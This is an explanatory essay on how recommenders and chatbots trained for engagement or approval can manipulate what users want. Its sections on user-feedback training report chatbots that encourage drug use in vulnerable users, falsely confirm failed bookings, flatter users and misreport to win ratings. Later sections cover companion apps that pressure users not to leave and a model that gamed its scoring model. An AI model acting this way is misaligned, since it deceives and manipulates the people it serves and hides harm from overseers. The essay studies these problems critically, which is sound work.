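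Kanwal and Tran replace the penalty with two limits. One caps the gap between the user's expected preferences and the baseline at every step, and the other caps the sum of those gaps over time. Enough extra engagement can outweigh a penalty, but it can't permit a system to exceed a cap. In the two-topic example, interest in B is 0.5 above its starting level from the second step on, so a cap of 0.2 would rule out B however many clicks it brought. But the limits compare averages, so if a designer calculated them for a whole population, a feed that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right could appear to have no influence.

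Ordinary growth is harder than either case because nobody has a goal in mind. A boy who loves cartoons at 12 will probably want something else at 16, whatever the feed does. The first baseline holds the service to his tastes at 12. The second allows some growth, but not the kind that comes from following one interest to the next, because a random feed makes that difficult. Under the third, he would have to say at 12 which tastes he would endorse at 16, which he can't know. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't grasp beforehand.

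A Google DeepMind model shows how holding people to their past values could slow their adaptation to social change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what the assistants have learned, while the values that suit the society around them change. Suppose those values jump from 0 to 1. At each step, experience closes 10% of the gap between a person's values and the new ones, while the assistant pulls the person 40% of the way back to its record, which is still 0. Ignoring the model's other influences, the person settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and moves further only as the assistant updates its record. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in and recommend assistants that adapt. But they assume the pull towards the past, so their model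 can't establish how strong the effect is in real life.

### The argument for meta-preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that no solution to preference manipulation will work unless it accounts for meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, like Frankfurt's second-order desires. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom cooking.

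A designer needs to know which preferences people want to have in future, because a person with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it. People also care about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these wishes preference-change preferences. For example, a listener may be happy to discover jazz through a friend or a course, but object if a music service steered her towards it to keep her subscription.

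Recommenders cause some shifts in what users want that users welcome and others that they don't. Ashton and Franklin write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" for telling the two apart. A welcome shift can be just as large as an unwelcome one and come about through the same chain of causes, so a method that looks only at size and causes can't distinguish them.

This seems right about telling good influence from bad, but a designer doesn't always have to make that distinction. A company that only wants to stop rewarding its system for changing users' political opinions can mark those opinions as off limits without asking users anything. It also gives up any changes users would welcome, which may be acceptable for politics but would defeat the purpose of a language course.

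Ashton and Franklin suggest that a company could learn people's meta-preferences by asking for consent before a recommendation that is likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. A service could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is how they see themselves. Asking for consent requires the same forecast of preference shifts as the penalty does. Both methods depend on users answering, and most people ignore the controls they already have.

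Asking people what they want can also create the preference it is meant to discover. Brown imagines that the lawyer who would rather paint becomes frustrated with her career only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in it. That may be good for her, but a company that chooses the questions has some power over the answers. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might influence people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with full permission. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to change, since a new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Nobody seems to have measured how much harder they are to change.

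### When the system can change the judge

In 2024 Carroll and colleagues asked more generally whose wants a system should satisfy if it can change what someone wants. They add a set of "cognitive states" to the usual states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. These cognitive states include anything that affects how a person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each one has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one to another. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

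In the example with Bob, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. As a sceptic, Bob gives doing nothing 10 points and conspiracy theories −100. As a believer, he gives doing nothing −100 and conspiracy theories 100. Showing him the theories makes him a believer, and he becomes a sceptic again if the system stops. If he starts as a sceptic, the totals over ten steps are:

| Who judges | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
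| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob the sceptic | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob the believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

No policy is best for both Bobs, so the designer has to decide whose judgement counts. A long-horizon recommender that maximises engagement in effect uses the last row and converts Bob.

The 2024 paper compares eight possible standards using several examples. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. In another, Diana is on the sofa scrolling through her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more.

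| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Bob, a sceptic | Derek | Diana, tired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything | Converts him | Makes him a poet | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, about everything | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
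| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter their course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
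| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

The first two standards permit bad influence because the system can change users so that they approve of the result. Final reward is the worse of the two, since it doesn't count the objections Bob had before his conversion. Initial reward avoids that problem, but it makes Derek miserable for an ambition he no longer has, and it would keep Bob in his beliefs if he started as a believer. Natural shifts, the standard closest to the random baseline and to path-specific objectives, also makes Derek miserable, because without the system he would still want to be a poet.

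The constrained standard and ParetoUD are safe in all three cases because they lead the system to do nothing. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system, and then rules out any policy that another acceptable one improves on. Every conspiracy theory leaves the sceptical Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so ParetoUD rejects them all. It rejects the nudges because the tired Diana considers them worse than having no system.

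Someone could defend the real-time standard by saying that Bob is better off as a believer, 800 points to 100. That assumes a point is worth the same to the believer as to the sceptic, which philosophers and economists dispute even for one person at different times. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes weighing a person's past, present and future values together, but the designer still has to choose the weights, and that choice can change the outcome. If we apply a simple version of this to the first two rows of Bob's table, equal weights favour converting him, while giving the sceptic's values more than about 65% of the weight favours leaving him a sceptic.

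The most important result concerns Bob and Diana, whose cases have the same numbers and transitions and differ only in their labels. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but no general rule based only on the mathematics can do both. This supports Ashton and Franklin's argument, since the missing information could be what each person thinks of the change. Carroll and colleagues list the lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation of their model and suggest letting people's reward functions score the move from one cognitive state to another.

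Kanwal and Tran build on the model by treating meta-preferences as limits on what the system may do. They would cap the system's influence and require that it doesn't set people's short-term wants against their values, doesn't make their factual beliefs less accurate, and keeps their options open when it is unsure what they want. They also require reflective endorsement, measured by asking the person at the end of the period. On its own, this test would have the same flaw as final reward, because Bob the believer would endorse his conversion. The cap on influence has to prevent this, and Kanwal and Tran leave both its size and the choice of baseline to whoever builds the system.

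A company would learn most by asking users what they want early, before the feed has had much time to influence them. On a calm Sunday, Diana might well agree to nudges on evenings when she won't want them, and Bob, if asked while still a sceptic, would presumably refuse the conspiracy theories. Their answers would distinguish two cases that the reward functions can't. Once Bob believes the theories, he will probably ask for more of them.

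## Chatbots trained on user engagement and approval

A feed can show Bob only the conspiracy videos that people have already made, but a chatbot can write him a new theory that mentions his street and answers his last objection. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models, which compose a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With only two sensible choices for each of 50 tokens, a model could write about a quadrillion different replies, whereas Twitter's 2023 ranker chose from about 1,500 posts.

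A company can't rate a chatbot's replies for quality in advance, as it can with videos in a catalogue, because the chatbot writes them during the conversation. Users also tell chatbots about their worries, plans and opinions, so a chatbot can tailor its replies to a person without a long record of clicks.

Shortening the time horizon also protects chatbot users less than it protects feed users. If a chatbot talks a user into something in a single reply and the user gives that reply a thumbs-up, training rewards the persuasion immediately.

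Companies usually train a language model first on a huge amount of text and then on people's ratings of its replies. Paid annotators have traditionally supplied these ratings. Users' ratings are free, but they come from the people the chatbot is talking to, so the chatbot can learn what pleases each kind of user.

### Training on simulated users' approval

An early controlled test of this risk came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. There were four kinds of conversation, each only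 one or two exchanges long:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. They made their choice and then rated the chatbot's later replies.
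- In political conversations, users approved of agreement.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four set-ups. It encouraged drug use and theft, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. In the advice conversations, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, because simulated users who made that choice enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last set-up is unrealistic.

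Assuming that everyone in therapy rewards bad advice is also unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. Those whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else. It could still identify them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

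A company that looked at average satisfaction would miss the harmful advice, because 98% of users would get good advice. The chatbot's written reasoning wouldn't necessarily reveal it either. A trained model that reasoned before replying nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

As in the polarisation simulation, the researchers made the users reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. But it does show that a small minority is enough, and the researchers got similar results with Google's larger Gemma models. Training over as many as ten steps produced no more harm than training over one or two, but it was unstable, so this result is weak evidence of what a better long-horizon method would learn.

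### When the chatbot can't tell who wants flattery

Real users who want to hear that they are right rarely say so. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what a chatbot learns when some users hide this wish. The researchers used RLVER, a published method for training empathetic chatbots, in which a language model plays the users and the reward is the simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation. In the standard version, about a quarter of the simulated users (24.6%) secretly hope the chatbot will tell them they weren't to blame. The researchers varied this share from zero to 50%.

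They then gave the trained chatbots 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault. Training without any validation-seekers left this figure at 34–36%. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The chatbot could still distinguish posters found at fault from the others as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both groups.

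Suppose, for example, that 100 users are all in the wrong. Ten of them want validation, and give the chatbot 1 point for agreeing with them and 0 for criticising them. The other 90 slightly prefer honesty, and give it 0.6 for criticism and 0.5 for agreement.

| What the chatbot does | Points from the 10 | Points from the 90 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criticises everyone | 0 | 54 | 54 |
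| Agrees with everyone | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Agrees only with the 10 | 10 | 54 | 64 |

A chatbot does best by flattering only the 10 validation-seekers if it can identify them, and by flattering everyone if it can't, because those 10 care more about the answer than the other 90 users do. In practice, the shift between the two was gradual. When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot during training what each user wanted, it mostly switched to targeting. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and it sided less often than before training with other posters who were at fault.

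Hiding information about users therefore prevents targeting but may spread the flattery to users who prefer honesty. The experiment used simulated users and mainly one small model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial chatbot.

### How much people reward agreement

People seem to like chatbots that take their side. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 2,405 participants, as Lee describes in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026). After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

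In an October 2026 experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that people enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were more inclined to return to it, while those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The popular chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one. A company that used return visits to choose between the agreeable and challenging chatbots would pick the agreeable one, even though people felt they learned less from it.

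But agreement is often right, and ratings don't reward it as uniformly as these results might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), examined three collections of human ratings used to study or train chatbots. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right.

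The collections differed most where agreeing with the user does harm. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer. In Community Alignment, a project that recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points, so raters in some settings penalise flattery.

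Information about the user can also make a chatbot agree when it shouldn't. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, without any further training. A company that gives its chatbot a memory of each user may therefore make it more flattering even if it never trains the chatbot on users' approval.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

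OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ("Sycophancy" is the field's term for telling users what they want to hear.)

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the problem. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of the user made the flattery worse, but no evidence that memory generally does so. Because OpenAI released the changes together,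 this episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did on their own.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour before the release found no serious problem, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

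The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to try models on volunteers first.

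OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on users' ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

In May 2025, after the old model had been restored, ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed more than a million words of transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Such tools protect users only if the company runs them on live conversations and acts on the results.

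### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbots

Meta deliberately tunes its social chatbots for engagement, whereas OpenAI presented the flattery as an accident. People can create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions, with the stated goal of increasing the breadth and depth of engagement.

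For each new version, annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. Meta trains a separate model to predict their choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. It then tests the new chatbot on real users for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic each on the new and old versions.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Breadth is the average share of periods (presumably days) in the test week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once, though Nie and colleagues don't specify what they count.

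Reinforcement learning here improves only the next reply in a conversation. The seven-day tests act as an outer loop with a longer horizon, favouring versions that bring people back later in the week.

Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but decided these predictions were too easy to game to use as direct rewards. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is often thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, not to a useful clarifying question that came before it. Meta still uses both predictions to help choose example replies for training, so they still influence the chatbot, though less than they would as direct rewards.

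The twelfth version had the problem Meta was guarding against, because it had learned to score well on one scoring model rather than to engage people. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to the scoring model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time according to the one trained on internal conversations. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Meta now tries to keep the first win rate below 65%. This limit helps the company avoid a chatbot that fails to engage people, but it does not protect users from one that engages them too well.

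The paper reports many other measures, including unnecessary refusals, preachy tone, emoji use and how well the chatbot follows its character's description. Meta also screens conversations for safety and privacy. But none of the reported measures covers loneliness, sleep, dependence, regret, time spent with other people or sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, but this describes the chatbot's tone rather than the user's mood.

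Averages can also hide heavy use. Suppose 100 people each chat for 10 minutes a week. Depth rises by 20% if a new version leads everyone to chat for 12 minutes, or if it leads 10 people to chat for 30 minutes and leaves the other 90 unchanged. The first case seems harmless, but the second might include people who are becoming dependent. Meta could distinguish the two with data it already has.

### Models competing for an audience

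Engagement can also reward a model for misleading people about the world. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One method trained the model on the winning versions, and a second also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

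The table gives the results of the second method. A trained model no more persuasive than the original would win 50% of contests.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
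| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate, so models don't always have to mislead people to win an audience.

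El and Zou's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

The researchers checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Persuasiveness learned from simulated customers can therefore carry over to real ones, though the result doesn't show that people were persuaded by the misleading pitches in particular.

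### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

A goodbye is a good test of whether a chatbot serves its user, because the user has just said what they want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers then classified the replies.

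Replies aimed at keeping the user from leaving made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some pleaded, and some role-played holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, had none. The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

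To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies at random and could then leave or continue.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
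| Role-played grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies increased engagement. The hint worked by making people curious, while several others worked partly by making people angry. Enjoyment didn't explain the increase for any of them. Among a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings. A company that counted messages would record all these extra messages as success. In a further experiment, though, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app and criticise it to others, so the company may lose users in the long run.

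The audit can't show what causes the apps' replies. A company may have written instructions that encourage them, training on engagement may have reinforced them, or the model may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. A reward for getting another message within ten minutes, like the signal Meta tested, would favour such replies.

The evidence on how companion chatbots affect people over months is mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage extreme emotional dependence, reviews studies that link companion use to greater loneliness, and others in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion, so without an experiment it is hard to tell whether companion use causes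 loneliness or results from it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful urges in therapy conversations even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The safety examples did improve its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

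Filtering worked better. The researchers had another language model remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often reduced harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed these replies because a remark about the weather seems harmless.

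Instructions can make a chatbot less sycophantic after it has been trained. In a Georgia Tech simulation that Lee describes, telling a chatbot not to simply agree reduced replies that supported delusions by 73.8%. But users can't count on the same protection when they ask for honesty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training made the chatbot 13 percentage points more likely to side with posters who were at fault, and 11 points more likely even when the posters had asked it to tell them if they were wrong.

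The clearest success in that experiment came from leaving validation-seekers out of the training, which then added no flattery. A company can't exclude such people from its users, but it can choose its annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data reward correcting users when they are wrong. Replacing users' reactions with an outside judge is less effective if the judge can read those reactions. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate whole conversations without telling it what the user wanted, about three-quarters of the effect remained.

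Companies also need tests designed for this problem, because standard benchmarks missed most of the harm in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues' method, which compares replies to people who are and aren't in the wrong, did detect it. A company can check for targeting by giving the chatbot the same request from users with different traits, as Williams and colleagues did. Manipulative goodbyes are even easier to find, since 200 scripted farewells per app were enough to reveal large differences between apps. Flourish's result suggests that a companion app can avoid them entirely.

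Company policies have less evidence behind them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but outsiders can't see which rewards the company uses. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that OpenAI bars this version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user, and asks why adults don't get the same protection. By October the child safety group Common Sense Media had tested the teenagers' version and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

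Companies can measure users' welfare directly. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes research with the MIT Media Lab, including a randomised trial of how chatbot use affects people. Meta already randomly assigns users to different versions of its characters. It could ask some of those users about loneliness, sleep and time with friends, and run the test for months instead of a week.

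## When the owner wants something other than the designer

A designer can propose a longer test, a survey about sleep or a penalty for changing users' tastes, but the owner of the service decides whether to adopt it. The owner receives the revenue, and an objective that is better for users may bring in less.

### What an extra minute is worth

A service funded by advertising usually earns more when people stay longer. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, put Facebook's 2020 revenue at $86 billion. Nearly all of it came from selling advertisers the attention of almost three billion users, including those on Instagram. That is about $29 per user a year, or 8 cents a day. If the average user spent 40 minutes a day (an assumed figure), each minute brought in about 0.2 cents. One more minute a day from every user would then be worth about $2.2 billion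 a year, if revenue rose in proportion.

A user gains from an extra minute on a platform only if it's better than whatever else they could be doing. Advertisers want sales, so they gain little from a minute in which people scroll past their advertisements. The designer is normally an employee, who gains by doing whatever the company rewards. In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) said that performance ratings drive pay, and that the staff who develop its apps have goals for both engagement and safety. It added that it wouldn't consider a team successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content.

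### How a company can select for manipulation without intending it

As explained earlier, a company that uses A/B tests to choose between versions of its feed is in effect a long-horizon optimiser, even if every ranker it tests is short-horizon. The effects can accumulate because each new version builds on earlier winners. Simple statistics show how much manipulation this process could allow.

Suppose each new version changes return visits by q + h. Here q is the part that comes from serving people better, and h the part that comes from making them more anxious or more dependent on the app. Engineers propose versions without knowing either number, so suppose q and h vary independently around zero, in the usual bell-shaped way, with variances σ_q² and σ_h². The test reveals only the total, s. Among versions with the same total, the average contribution of h is

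E[h | q + h = s] = s × σ_h² / (σ_q² + σ_h²)

If q varies four times as much as h, a fifth of every measured gain comes from making people anxious or dependent. Once the engineers have found the easy improvements, q may vary no more than h, and the share rises to half. Twenty launches that each add 0.1% to return visits would then include about one percentage point of gain that users might not welcome, even if every engineer involved meant well.

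No one knows the true share for any real feed. To estimate it, a company would have to add a measure that q and h affect differently, such as users' regret the next morning.

### Facebook's change of objective in 2018

Facebook is the best-documented case of an owner changing its objective. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

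In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and that this would be good for the business in the long run. At the end of that month, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the service had already cut the time people spent on it by roughly 5%.

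The documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, as an employee explained in an internal training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the points that Facebook gave each interaction in the first half of 2018:

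| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had roughly five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If friends counted in full, fifty likes from friends were worth 50 points, while ten significant comments in a quarrel between strangers, at 30 points each before the multiplier, were worth 90.

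Facebook chose these numbers in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore reflected both what users valued and what kept them posting. Many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, for example, yet a reshare with enough text earned the full 30 points.

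An internal Facebook note from November 2019 describes the change as good for most metrics throughout 2018, including revenue and the number of people using Facebook each day. Its effect on users is less clear. Slightly more people reported the highest level of satisfaction, but Hagey and Horwitz write that in repeated surveys that summer many users felt their feeds had got worse.

### The warnings

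In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded his most divisive material. One post about the supposed faults of white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti was not neutral, since his business depended on Facebook traffic. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true well beyond BuzzFeed. The researcher warned in a memo that the financial incentives the ranking created did not appear to be aligned with the company's mission.

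Political parties adapted as well. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, and that the team blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties gave them a similar explanation. These accounts come from the parties themselves, which have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their insults. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise began with the Catalan crisis of late 2017, which could explain it by itself.

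Facebook had tested three versions of the scale on some of its users before launch. Those tests could hardly have predicted these reactions, because a party has no reason to rewrite its posts when a change affects only a small fraction of its audience.

### The fixes, and the rule for launching them

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, focused on reshares. The ranking gave a post extra credit if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing this credit for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

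Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to a test but didn't think Facebook could apply the change broadly. She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This rule put the fix at a disadvantage. The team wanted to remove credit from posts that scored well on MSI for bad reasons, so success would probably lower MSI. When a company rejects any change that lowers the measure that caused a problem, it can only make corrections that happen not to lower that measure.

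Facebook was willing to go further in emergencies. An internal plan called *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a month-long trial in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. It tested three measures that the team intended for crises: a speed limit on reshares, a limit on the length of reshare chains, and removal of the extra credit. The trial covered 4% of users, a quarter of them as controls.

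Another safeguard failed on the posts with the highest scores. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and a post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even after it was halved.

The "angry" emoji shows that the corrections were slow and that they could be made without losing engagement. From 2017 each of the five new reactions counted as five likes, although Facebook told the news site Mashable that they counted only a little more than likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. That July, staff proposed cutting the weight of angry reactions, but executives rejected the idea at the last minute. Facebook set the weight to zero in September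 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the *Washington Post* headline singled out anger when every new reaction had the same weight. That is fair, and angry reactions also contributed little to the total score. Facebook counted 429 million of them a week in 2020. Even at five points each, they would have added 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. But angry reactions were concentrated on the posts where they did the most harm.

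Facebook acted much faster when its own usage figures fell. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September it was using a different mixture, with more video, in 11 countries. That took about five months, while the change to the angry reaction took more than a year from the first proposal.

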